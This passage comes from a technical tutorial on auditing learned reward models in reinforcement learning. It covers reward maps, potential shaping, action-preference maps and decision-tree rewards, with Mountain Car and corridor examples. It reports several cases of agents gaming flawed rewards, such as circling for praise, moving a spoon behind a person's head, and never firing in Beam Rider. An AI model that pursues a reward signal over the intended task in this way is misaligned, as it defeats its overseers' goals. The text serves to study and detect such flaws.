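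Praise for trying works like the offset b. Suppose the agent in the corridor gets praise at every step, whatever it does, on top of the 10 for reaching the goal. Because the praise stops at the goal, staying in the corridor forever can be worth more than taking the detour. At γ = 0.95, this happens when the praise averages more than 0.53 per step. At γ = 0.99, an average of just over 0.10 is enough. A high discount factor makes early penalties less likely to rule out a detour, but it also reduces the amount of endless praise needed to do so.

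Knox and Stone found this pattern in Mountain Car. They trained new agents on each of 19 trainers' reward models, using a range of discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible result at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99, with the car still short of the flag when each attempt was cut off at 400 steps. The agents often did well at first and then got worse. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five were going round in circuits.

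These agents had learned to collect predicted praise. With each of the 19 models, the agent collected more of it per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The reward models scored circling above reaching the flag, so they ruled out the swing even if they scored each part of it well.

TAMER avoids the problem by setting γ to 0, so the agent always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback at that moment. Such an agent doesn't pursue endless praise, but it also won't accept an early penalty to reach the flag. If the trainer disapproves of driving left, the agent won't do it, however much praise would follow later. The 19 trainers had taught agents of this kind and may have adapted their feedback to them. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which people taught agents that already used the discount factor under test. The results supported the same conclusion.

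Another option is to make the task continue after the agent reaches the goal, so that finishing no longer cuts off the praise. Knox and Stone report in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* that this reduced the problem in simple tasks and sometimes solved it. But the problem returned when the learner updated its estimates more often for nearby states than for distant ones.

The agent's appearance may also affect how much people praise it. In a pilot study with 14 people, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) found that a robot received 2.65 positive responses for each negative one when it had a cute face, and 1.71 when it had a plainer face. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061).

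### Features that happen to go with success

A reward model can become biased even when the preferences it is trained on are perfectly consistent. If the preferred Mountain Car clips mostly show the car on the right-hand hill, a model can predict people's choices well just by giving higher scores to positions further right. Similarly, a text reward model may learn to give hedged answers lower scores if the preferred answers in its data mostly sound confident.

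Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem on three simulated robot tasks. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons computed from the true reward, then used the reward models to train agents. The reward models correctly predicted more than 90 percent of comparisons not used in training, but the agents did badly.

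| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher return to the agent trained on it than to the more successful agent trained on the true reward, so poor training of the agents does not explain these results. In the target-reaching task, the returns were 45.0 and 3.4, respectively.

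In the feeding task, nearly all the clips showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned to give higher reward for a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, rather than for a smaller distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the agent got more reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast arm movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the data, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin.

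High test accuracy does little to rule out a bias, because the test comparisons come from the same kind of clips as the training data, and the agent later reaches situations unlike those in the clips. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy produced worse agents than others with 98.5 percent. If few clips show a necessary detour, a reward model can score it wrongly and still get nearly every test comparison right.

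The choice of inputs to the reward model also matters. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. But when the reward model for feeding received no information about the food, the agent's success rate fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent, because the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Withholding this information from the agent did much less harm, since an agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food.

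### Attaching reasons to preferences

A bare comparison doesn't tell the reward model which feature mattered to the person. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, the vector ψ, and a trainable network turns each clip into a vector φ. The method then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason,

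φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

and a remainder. Training pushes the reward from φ∥ to account for the person's choice. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the reward from the remainder to be equal for both clips, so that irrelevant features can't explain the choice.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in training and blue in the test. After training on this task and one other, an ordinary reward model predicted 60 percent of the test preferences correctly, and the stricter version predicted 82 percent. When the models worked from camera images, the ordinary model's accuracy was 17 percent and the stricter version's was 71 percent, so the ordinary model gave the wrong cube a higher reward about five times in six.

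Giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons was enough to reach 78 percent accuracy on the version without images. But not every task gained. With training on four tasks, accuracy on one of them, pulling the larger cube, fell from 91 to 86 percent.

All these tests used simulated robots and computer-generated reasons, and Hwang and colleagues note that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect. Reasons can also be mistaken. Someone who overestimates the power of the Mountain Car's engine might explain a choice by saying "it moves towards the flag". The method would then tie the reward more closely to moving right, and the swing to the left would probably score even worse.

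## Plotting the reward over the state space

A reward map is a plot of the learned reward over all or part of the state space. In a task with only two state variables, such as Mountain Car, an auditor can see the whole reward at once, including in regions that a trained agent never visits. A map is therefore a good place to look for underrated behaviours, which rarely appear in recordings of the agent.

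### Making a reward map

The auditor starts by choosing a grid of states. In Mountain Car, positions from −1.2 to 0.6 in steps of 0.02 and velocities from −0.07 to 0.07 in steps of 0.002 give 91 × 71 = 6,461 states. The reward model scores each state, and the auditor colours the grid by score.

If the model also takes the action as an input, the auditor holds the action fixed and can draw one map per action. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) does this for a small two-dimensional environment, with the action fixed at zero. If the model also takes the next state, the auditor should calculate it from the environment's equations, because an arbitrary next state could describe a jump that the car can't make. In a task with many variables, the auditor has to fix most of them, because a grid that covers them all soon becomes too large.

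The colour scale can hide a bias. In *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*, the penalty in the corner that the agent has to leave grew from −1.6 to −107 during training. On a scale wide enough to include −107, a difference of 2 would be invisible. *SLOPE* (2026) leaves successful states out of its plots because their very high predicted rewards would distort the picture. This makes smaller differences easier to see, but the auditor can no longer compare a penalty along the way with the reward for success.

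The map should also mark where the training data lie. A neural network returns a number for every state, so the map looks just as complete where the model had no data. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, note that a reward learned from demonstrations is undefined in states the demonstrations don't cover. They checked their data for a door-opening task by plotting the gripper's positions next to a histogram of the rewards. They warn that data can cover positions well without covering the stages of the task. For example, clips of a Mountain Car that never builds up speed might cover the valley floor thoroughly but include none of the high-speed states there that a successful car must pass through.

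### What a bias against a needed region looks like

An auditor who knows the environment's equations can work out which states the agent must visit. In Gymnasium's Mountain Car, the car can get over the right-hand hill only if it first turns round at a position of about −0.85 or further left, even with full throttle from there on. Every successful attempt therefore visits the leftmost fifth of the map.

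With position on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical axis, a penalty for being on the left hill appears as a dark strip along the left edge. A penalty for moving left darkens the lower half of the map, where velocities are negative. A penalty for the "accelerate left" action leaves no pattern within any one map, but makes the whole map for that action darker than the maps for the other two actions.

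To judge whether a dark region matters, the auditor can draw a successful trajectory on the map and add up the scores along it. A car that turns round at position −0.9 spends about 15 steps to the left of −0.85. Suppose each of those steps scores −1, reaching the flag scores 10 and everything else scores 0. The trajectory then totals −5 before discounting, so the car does better to stay in the valley, which totals 0. If reaching the flag scored 100, the map would have the same dark strip, but the trajectory would total 85.

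Maps of learned rewards have exposed mistakes. A heatmap in *Argumentative Reward Learning* (2022) shows the reward learned by a model trained on 100 human preferences. The model had overfitted its data and gave high reward for moving down near the starting state. A method that generalised the same preferences to further cases produced a more sensible map and raised the model's test score from 0.798 to 0.847.

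A reward can be harmful even if its map has no suspicious dark regions. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a Mountain Car agent that received a bonus for displacement and learned to avoid the flag so that it could keep collecting the bonus. If the bonus counts displacement in both directions, the map shows both hills as bright, and the auditor cannot tell from it that the agent will avoid the flag.

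### Simplifying the reward before plotting it

A map can also look alarming when the reward is harmless. In the corridor, potential shaping penalised every move left, but the penalties cancelled over the whole detour. Jenner and Gleave therefore look for the simplest reward, r′, that differs from the learned reward only by potential shaping, and plot r′ instead. The search adjusts the potential Φ by gradient descent and needs only the reward model's outputs, so it works for any kind of model.

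"Simplest" needs a definition, and Jenner and Gleave try two. A sparse reward is close to zero on most transitions, so a reader can concentrate on the few that matter. A smooth reward changes little from one step to the next, so a reader can follow the trend. The corresponding costs are averages over a chosen set of transitions:

J_sparse = E[ f(r′(s, a, s′)) ]

J_smooth = E[ f(r′(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − r′(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₂)) ]

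Here f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). The logarithm penalizes a few large values less heavily, because doubling a large value adds little to the penalty.

The corridor example shows why it helps to try several costs. The table gives the average cost along the detour's nine moves, for the true reward and for the same reward with the earlier misleading potential (three times the position).

| Cost | True reward | With shaping |
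|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, absolute value | 1.11 | 3.01 |
| Sparsity, logarithm | 0.27 | 1.38 |
| Smoothness, absolute value | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| Smoothness, logarithm | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The true reward scores better than the shaped one on three of the four cost functions. The shaped reward scores better on smoothness with absolute values, because the true reward jumps from 0 to 10 on the last move. Jenner and Gleave regard a low score on any one cost function as sufficient but not necessary for a readable reward, and suggest giving the user the best result under each.

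They tested the method on a 10 × 10 gridworld, small enough to plot the reward for every possible transition. Each square contains a circle, coloured by the reward for staying there, and four triangles, coloured by the rewards for leaving in each direction, so one plot shows up to 500 rewards.

The experiment used two true rewards. One pays 1 on a single goal square in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere, and the other favours a particular diagonal path to the goal. Each was then hidden under three kinds of shaping, one based on the number of steps to the goal, one on the negative of that number, and one on random values. Maps of the shaped rewards were hard to read, especially when the shaping was random. After the search, the maps looked much like the originals, even for the path reward, which isn't sparse.

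### Noise that shaping cannot remove

The search worked less well on learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models for the same gridworlds from either synthetic preferences or an expert's demonstrations. With preferences, the goal square tended to stand out a little more after the search, but the maps still looked very noisy. The rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true ones, and the search could not remove the difference.

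One possible explanation is that the search failed to find the right potential, but the tests with hand-made shaping count against this, because the same search found simple rewards there. Jenner and Gleave ran a similar check in Mountain Car, where they added three kinds of shaping to the true reward. With the logarithmic costs, the search removed the two simpler kinds exactly, apart from a constant, and greatly simplified the more complex one. None of the results had the noise that remained in the learned rewards.

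The mathematics of shaping also suggests that the leftover noise reflects real errors. Shaping changes the return of every attempt from a given start by the same amount, so it can't remove a difference between two attempts. In the corridor, a penalty of 2.5 for each move left lowers the value of the detour by 7.13 compared with staying put, whatever potential the search tries. But the search can move the penalty to other steps, so a dark patch on a simplified map may mark a real penalty without marking where the original model applied it.

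A real error may still be harmless if the reward will be used in only one environment, because changes other than potential shaping are also safe there. For example, reward can move between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same. Jenner and Gleave note that a larger class of changes might remove more of the noise but could alter the best policy in some other environment.

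Noise also makes a systematic bias harder to see, but an auditor can reduce the noise by averaging over regions. If the errors are independent and typically about 0.5 in size, an average over 100 grid points is off by only about 0.05, so a bias of 0.5 across the left hill would stand out. In practice, a neural network makes similar errors at neighbouring states, so averaging helps less.

### Reward curves along a trajectory

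Mountain Car has too many transitions to plot, infinitely many, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time while an expert policy drove the car through five attempts. They did this for two reward models, one learned from preferences based on the true reward and the other from preferences based on a shaped version, to imitate people who already reward partial progress. The search simplified both curves, especially the one with shaping, but both remained noisy.

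Such a curve shows rewards only for what the expert does. It can reveal a low score for the swing to the left, because the expert makes that swing. But the expert never idles in the valley, so the curve doesn't show whether the swing scores higher than that failed attempt. An auditor can check by scoring an idle car with the same reward model and comparing the two returns. The simplification has a similar limit. In Mountain Car, the search fitted its potential to transitions from the same distribution as the plot, so the simplified reward could be just as messy as the original outside that distribution.

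A curve that rises along a successful trajectory is also weak evidence that the reward model measures progress on the task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. One common test measures how closely a model's scores rise with time on successful videos. A control that ignored the video and returned the elapsed time got a perfect 1.000 on this test, better than every model. When the robot lost ground or never finished, the scores from nearly two thirds of the models usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

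Failed attempts are more revealing. In one video, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocks the shelf over at 19.6 seconds, undoing its progress. Liang and colleagues plotted nine models' scores over this video. Five models' scores dropped when the shelf fell, while two ended higher than they were before the fall.

Liang and colleagues also describe the bias against detours. A model that scores a robot by how close the scene looks to the goal can count a necessary step back as lost progress, for instance when the robot withdraws its gripper to get a better hold. In their tests, the median model built for robots wrongly predicted a drop in progress on a quarter of the transitions where the task was advancing. This figure covers every kind of progress, so it doesn't show how much worse the models do on detours.

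Other researchers have found uneven reward curves on expert trajectories. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots a reward based on the match between an image and a written goal, and reports that the curve only partly follows the expert's progress. *MARVL* (2026) uses a similar curve, from a robot pressing a button, to illustrate misaligned rewards. An auditor can use a dip in such a curve to decide where to look, but the dip may be harmless reward shaping.

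### CLIP rewards for CartPole and Mountain Car

*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) plots a reward that was not trained for the task. The reward comes from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture and a text into vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when the picture and text match better. For Mountain Car, the text was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag".

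Much of a picture has nothing to do with the goal. To reduce its influence, Rocamonde and colleagues added a neutral description, "a car in the mountain". Write s, g and b for the vectors of the picture, the goal and the neutral description, each scaled to length 1, and proj(s) for the point nearest to s on the line through b and g. The regularised reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²

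With α = 0, the reward is the plain cosine similarity. With α = 1, only differences along the line from the neutral description to the goal affect the reward.

They plotted this reward against the car's position in Mountain Car and against the pole's angle in CartPole, another standard task, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They then trained agents on the rewards.

| Environment | Shape of the reward plot | Trained agents |
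|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Highest with the pole upright, at every α | 100% success for most α |
| Mountain Car, standard graphics | Roughly the right peak, but poorly shaped elsewhere | No success |
| Mountain Car, realistic textures | Well shaped with regularisation | 100% success for most α |

The plots predicted the results well, though three cases are too few to establish a rule. With the standard graphics, a peak in roughly the right place was not enough. Rocamonde and colleagues think these simple graphics are too unlike the images CLIP was trained on.

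The plot for the standard graphics doesn't show whether the reward ruled out the swing or only made it hard to find, because a reward that peaks at the flag can still give a higher total for staying in the valley. Attempts continued after the car reached the goal, so the car could keep collecting the higher reward at the top. In an attempt of 200 steps, for example, a car that arrives after 120 has 80 left at the top. If the states on the way score lower than the valley floor by an average of more than two thirds of the top's advantage over the floor, the car gets a higher total by staying in the valley.

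With textures and strong regularisation, the plot resembled the slope of the hill. A reward that exactly followed the height of the ground would be lowest at the bottom of the valley and rise on both sides. It would therefore favour backing up the left hill, the first part of the swing, over idling, even though it is based only on a description of the goal.

A plot of reward against position leaves out velocity, the other half of the car's state. This matters little for the CLIP reward, because CLIP scores a still image, which shows where the car is but not how fast it is moving. A reward model that takes velocity as an input could penalise all leftward motion, and a plot drawn at zero velocity would not show it. Velocity also helps determine a state's value to the agent. CLIP gives the same score to a car passing through −0.5 at high speed, which may be about to reach the flag, and a car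 at rest there, which still has to build up speed by swinging back and forth.

### Maps of newer vision-language rewards

More recent work tries to repair such rewards and uses maps to check the result. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, partly trained a CLIP-type model on the true reward so that it was usable but imperfect. They then adjusted it without the true reward, using known regularities of each task. In one task, a robot arm must move its tip to a target. Seen from above, all positions at the same distance from the target should score the same, so the method trains the model to give similar scores to rotated versions of a picture.

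They mapped this reward before and after the adjustment, and the adjusted map was closer to the map of the true reward. They also report that the EPIC distance to the true reward fell modestly, from 0.344 to 0.313. This distance compares two rewards after removing shaping and scale, and is 0 when they are equivalent. The tip can move straight to the target, so this map can't show how the model would score a detour.

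Their Mountain Car experiment is more relevant to detours, because its true reward already looks biased against the left hill. That reward equals the car's position plus 0.3, minus a tenth of the squared throttle, so a map of it gets steadily darker towards the left. The adjustment reduced the EPIC distance to this reward from 0.311 to 0.233, so the learned reward came to share more of that slope.

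The slope does not rule out the swing in their set-up, because attempts continue after the car reaches the flag. A car parked at the right-hand edge receives a reward of 0.9 per step. If the swing takes 120 steps and γ = 0.99, the rewards after it have a discounted value of 26.9 at the start, while idling on the valley floor forever has a value of −22.4. Idling therefore has the higher return only if the car averages less than −0.70 per step during the swing. At full throttle, that would require an average position to the left of −0.9, but a car swinging between two hills stays well to the right of that on average.

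The same map would be more worrying if attempts ended at the flag or after 200 steps. Idling would then earn about −19. A car that swung at full throttle for 120 steps, with its average position at the valley floor, would earn about −23, which is less than it would earn by idling.

The effect of a dark region on the map also depends on how the agent uses the scores. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) trains a model on a vision-language model's preferences between pictures. The scores serve as a potential, set to zero in end states, and the agent still receives the original reward for reaching the goal. A dark region can then slow learning but doesn't change which policies are optimal. If the same scores served directly as the reward, the dark region could rule out a necessary strategy.

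A map can also go out of date if the reward model keeps learning while the agent trains. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored the same expert demonstration with a reward model after 512,000 and 942,000 training steps, and the two curves differed considerably. An auditor should therefore map the version the agent will train on, and redo the map if the model changes.

Chen and colleagues also give an example in which no map of single states could represent the right reward. In their RingWorld task, an agent has to keep moving clockwise round a closed loop. No position on the loop is better than any other, so a reward based on position alone can't favour clockwise movement, and agents trained on such a reward failed. Agents succeeded when the reward was based on progress between an earlier picture and the current one. That reward depends on the direction of each move, which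 a map of positions doesn't show.

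## Mapping which action the reward favours in each state

An action-preference map shows which action the learned reward favours in each state, and by how much. Auditors can easily confuse two versions of this map, which define "favours" differently. The one-step map shows which action has the highest immediate reward, while the long-run map shows which action leads to the highest return if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

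### How to compute the two maps

Write r(s, a) for the learned reward for taking action a in state s, averaged over the possible outcomes. The one-step map shows

the action a with the highest r(s, a)

To draw the map, the auditor lists the states, works out where each action leads, scores each move with the reward model and colours each state by its highest-scoring action. The map does not depend on the discount factor. The Mountain Car grid of 6,461 states and three actions needs 19,383 scores.

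The long-run map shows

the action a with the highest Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of V\*(s′))

where V\*(s) is the highest Q\*(s, a) in state s. Each value depends on other values, so the auditor finds them by repetition, a method called value iteration. It starts with V(s) = 0 everywhere. In each sweep, the auditor computes r(s, a) + γV(s′) for every state and action from the previous sweep's values, then sets V(s) to the highest result. End states stay at 0. The sweeps stop when the values stop changing.

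After k sweeps, V(s) is the best return available in k steps, so the first sweep reproduces the one-step map. In a task with a time limit, k corresponds to the number of steps left, and the best action may depend on k.

When there are too many states to list, the auditor has to estimate Q\*. Q-learning does this from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state:

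Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ · (highest Q in s′)]

An estimated map can be wrong because the learner never found the right strategy. *Representation Learning for Continuous Action Spaces is Beneficial for Efficient Policy Learning* (2022) warns that a Mountain Car learner can miss the target early on and settle on not moving. Its map will then favour idling even if swinging back and forth would earn more reward. Starting some practice attempts near the goal reduces this risk.

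### The two maps in the corridor

In the corridor, the agent has to move three squares left to open the gate, and the learned reward subtracts c for each move left. At the start, moving left has an immediate reward of −c, while staying put and pushing against the shut gate both have 0. The one-step map therefore ranks moving left last for every positive c, whether or not the penalty does any harm.

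The long-run map distinguishes the two cases. These are the values at γ = 0.95 while the gate is shut:

| Position | Left, c = 1 | Best other action, c = 1 | Left, c = 3 | Best other action, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 3.78 | 3.59 | −1.92 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 5.03 | 4.78 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| −2 | 6.35 | 6.03 | 4.35 | 4.13 |

At c = 1, moving left is best in all three positions. At c = 3, it is still best at −1 and −2, but an agent at the start stays there.

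Stopping value iteration too early would hide this difference. At c = 1, the value of moving left from the start stays at −1 for eight sweeps. It rises to 3.78 on the ninth, because the goal is nine moves away.

The margins are also narrow. At c = 1, moving left from the start beats waiting by only 0.19, so an estimated value function with errors of 0.2 could make the map favour waiting there.

### Which map predicts the agent's behaviour

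The right map depends on how the agent uses the reward. TAMER's agents take the action with the highest predicted feedback, so the one-step map shows what they will do. For an agent that maximises return, the auditor needs the long-run map.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, compared Q-learning and TAMER on a 10 × 10 gridworld. When the feedback was the task's own one-step reward, Q-learning did well and TAMER did badly. They also give an example where the best move depends on the discount factor γ. Going left earns 4 at once and 10 a step later, while going right earns 10 at once and nothing afterwards. The one-step map always favours right, but the long-run map favours left when γ is above 0.6.

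Knox and colleagues prove that the maps agree if the highest reward in every state is 0. The best possible return from any state, V\*, is then 0, so Q\* equals the immediate reward. An exact advantage function has this property, so an auditor who knows that a "reward" is really an advantage can rely on the one-step map.

A one-step map can show the right action in every state even when the reward favours the wrong behaviour over time. Suppose a trainer in the corridor gives 1 for each move on the quickest route and 0 for anything else. The one-step map is then correct everywhere. But at position 2, with the gate open, finishing is worth 1, while pacing between positions 2 and 1 forever is worth 9.74. Shah and colleagues argue that Q-learning follows the trainer's intended policy under this kind of feedback, but their argument assumes that the feedback never stops, and in the corridor it stops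 at the goal.

### Why differences between actions matter

The score of one action means little without the scores of the alternatives. Potential shaping, for example, changes the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, −Φ(s). With the corridor's misleading potential and no charge, the values at position −1 change as follows:

| Action at −1 | Immediate reward with shaping | Long-run value without shaping | Long-run value with shaping |
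|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −2.70 | 6.98 | 9.98 |
| Stay | 0.15 | 6.63 | 9.63 |
| Right | 3.00 | 6.30 | 9.30 |

The shaped one-step map favours moving right, which is the worst action. The long-run values all rise by 3, so the gaps between them stay the same and moving left is still best. An auditor who plots these gaps therefore doesn't need to remove the shaping first.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in a given environment, the optimal advantages (the gaps in value between each action and the best one) determine the reward except for two changes that are harmless there: potential shaping and transfers of reward between the possible outcomes of an action.

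*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) combines both kinds of map in one picture of a 3 × 3 gridworld. Coloured wedges show the immediate reward for each move, and bold labels mark the best long-run actions. Two of the rewards, Sparse and Dense, have very different colours but are equivalent after shaping and rescaling. Two others, Path and Cliff, have the same best actions as long as every move goes where the agent intends. If the agent may slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a different row, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid a square with a penalty of 4. An auditor should therefore redraw the long-run map whenever the environment's dynamics change.

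*Landing the Lunar Lander with Human Feedback*, the data-labelling company Rapidata's account of its own product, describes a reward trained on 4,300 human labels for a simulated spacecraft that has to land gently. The company plotted the reward for firing the left engine minus the reward for firing the right one, in states where the craft was drifting down and to the right. The left engine scored higher, which Rapidata interprets as a reward for countering the drift. It plotted the difference because the left engine's score alone would reveal little if both engines scored high. A second plot shows a high reward for firing the main engine near the ground, but it omits the reward for coasting, so it doesn't show which of the two scores better.

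### Rewards built as decision trees

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn a reward whose rules a person can read, whereas with a neural network the auditor has to infer the rules from maps. Their reward is a tree of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 5.84. The tests assign each step of a trajectory to one of a small number of regions, each with a fixed score per step. A trajectory's return is the number of steps it spends in each region multiplied by that region's score, added up over all regions.

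The method first estimates from people's preferences how good each whole trajectory was. It then scores each region by averaging over the trajectories that passed through it:

score = Σ Nᵢgᵢ / Σ Nᵢ

Here Nᵢ is the number of steps trajectory i spends in the region, and gᵢ is the trajectory's estimated quality per step. The method splits a region when doing so reduces the spread of quality within it, then removes splits that don't improve its predictions of the preferences enough.

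This averaging can penalise a necessary step. Suppose a successful trajectory has a quality of 1 per step and spends 3 steps moving left, while a failed one has a quality of −1 per step and spends 12 steps moving left. The region for moving left then scores (3 − 12)/15 = −0.6, even though success required moving left.

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four tasks with about 600 comparisons each, roughly an hour of human work. The preferences came either from the true reward or from 62 people.

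| Task | Preferences from the true reward | Preferences from people |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (balance a pole) | Matched an agent trained on the true reward | Slightly worse than with simulated preferences |
| LunarLander | Slightly below that agent | Slightly worse than with simulated preferences |
| FoodLava (cross a maze to food) | Slightly below that agent | Crossed most of the maze but had no incentive to reach the food |
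| RoboCar (drive to a goal) | Matched that agent | Reached the goal only some of the time |

The RoboCar tree revealed what had gone wrong. It had eight regions:

| Region | Score per step |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.16 from the goal | 0.613 |
| Between 1.16 and 5.84 from the goal | 0.047 |
| Further away, above a central strip | −0.565 |
| Further away, below the strip | −0.458 |
| Further away, in the strip, facing away from the goal (two regions) | 0.149 and 0.254 |
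| Further away, in the strip, with the goal off to one side | −0.410 |
| Further away, in the strip, at other angles | −0.050 |

The car always started in the strip, facing right. In most of the successful trajectories in the data, the car drove straight ahead to a goal on the right, so the tree came to penalise leaving the strip. If the goal was behind the car, the car could collect reward by driving away from the goal.

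The scores are simple enough that we can check by hand whether this rules out reaching the goal. In one late attempt, the car spent 57 steps approaching the goal, 39 fairly near it and 104 next to it, for an undiscounted total of 62.7. In another, the goal was behind the car, which drove straight ahead for all 200 steps and collected 50.8. If turning round and reaching this goal also took 96 steps, leaving 104 next to it, those 96 steps would have to average more than about −0.13 for the trip to have the higher total. The tree could therefore rule out reaching goals that require long stretches outside the strip while still favouring easier ones.

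Limited exploration made the problem worse. By episode 50 the agent had learned to avoid the regions outside the strip, and Bewley and Lecue conclude that this early habit narrowed what it tried later. Visits to the goal region increased until about episode 700 and then declined.

None of the trees learned from human feedback split on the action, so every action in a given state had the same score. A one-step map of r(s, a) would therefore show no favoured action. An auditor can instead score the state that each action leads to, or use the long-run map.

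### The cost of a readable reward

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) measured how much performance is lost by using trees as reward models on three simulated aircraft tasks. Each reward model was trained on 1,000 simulated preferences, and the resulting agents were compared with a random policy and with an agent that had the true reward. The table shows how far the agents trained on learned rewards fell short of the true-reward agent, as a share of the gap between that agent and the random policy. Each figure is the median of ten runs.

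| Task | Neural network | Tree, improved splitting rule | Tree, original splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft | 0% | 12% | 28% |
| Chase an erratic aircraft | −3% | 4% | 13% |
| Approach a runway | 1% | 5% | 6% |

The improved rule chooses splits that directly reduce the number of wrongly predicted preferences. The trees had around 20 regions, few enough to read in full. One tree for the chase task correctly penalised flying below an altitude of 50, but its lowest split on distance was at 43.3, so it couldn't represent the ideal distance of 20. One region's score came from a single time step, so it is worth checking how much data each score is based on.

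These results depend on having suitable features, because a tree can split only on the quantities it is given. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, describe 30 features designed with the help of aerospace engineers, including every quantity that the true rewards used.

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, avoid hand-made features by learning every test in the tree directly from the preferences, even when the input is an image. Their CartPole tree mostly tested the pole's angle and hardly tested the cart's position, because in the training clips the pole usually fell before the cart left the track. The tree showed this gap before any agent had trained on the reward. Agents trained on it averaged at least 190 out of 200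 from the usual start, but less than 9 when they started near the edge of the track, where an agent trained on the true reward averaged 172.

In the Atari game Beam Rider, the tree gave no reward to states in which the player had just destroyed an enemy ship. The yellow flash of a hit looks like the flash when the player loses a life, and Kalra and Brown think the tree failed to distinguish the two. Agents trained on the reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired, so they survived without scoring. A neural network reward led to the same behaviour, but Kalra and Brown could not diagnose its fault before training an agent.

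The trees did worse than the neural network on Atari. In Beam Rider, the best average over the middle half of the results was 95 with a tree, compared with 255 with the network. In Breakout, the averages were 29 and 49. Both tree results used a blend of all the tree's regions, which a person can't trace to a few questions. Larger trees were also harder to read, even on much simpler images.

### Comparing the map with a successful trajectory

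An auditor who has a successful trajectory can compare its actions with the long-run map:

1. Confirm that the trajectory succeeds by the task's own standard, not by the learned reward.
2. For each step, look up the action's advantage, Q\* − V\*, under the learned reward. A negative value means that the map favours something else.
3. Multiply each advantage by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps already taken, and add up the results. If the environment has no randomness, the sum is the trajectory's return minus the best return available from the same start.
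4. From the start, follow the actions that the map favours. If they fail the task and the trajectory's sum is negative, the reward ranks that failure above the successful trajectory.
5. Repeat from other starting states.

In the corridor at c = 1, all nine moves of the detour have an advantage of 0. At c = 3, the first move has an advantage of −1.92 and the other eight have 0, so the whole loss occurs at the start.

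The fourth step matters because a reward may favour a different route that also succeeds. A Mountain Car at rest in the valley can start its swing in either direction, so a demonstration that starts left will not match a reward that favours starting right, even if that reward also leads to the flag. If staying put is worth exactly as much as the required action, the result depends on how the agent breaks ties.

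### When nobody knows a successful trajectory

The auditor can search for a successful trajectory without using the learned reward. One way is to replace that reward with 1 for success and 0 for everything else, then run value iteration again. With γ between 0 and 1, success is possible from any state with a positive value, and the best actions lead to it. In the corridor, nine sweeps are enough to find the detour. The auditor only needs a way to recognise success, which is often easier than judging the steps towards it. In a larger environment, a planning program might find a route, or a person might demonstrate one.

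If the search finds nothing, the auditor can follow the long-run map from many starting states and investigate any state where the agent stops short of the goal, or any loop it never leaves. In the corridor at c = 3, an agent following the map stays at the start. It would also stay there if a wall blocked the way to −3, so the auditor still has to check whether the task is possible before attributing the failure to the reward.

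## Probing the reward with altered inputs and alternative trajectories

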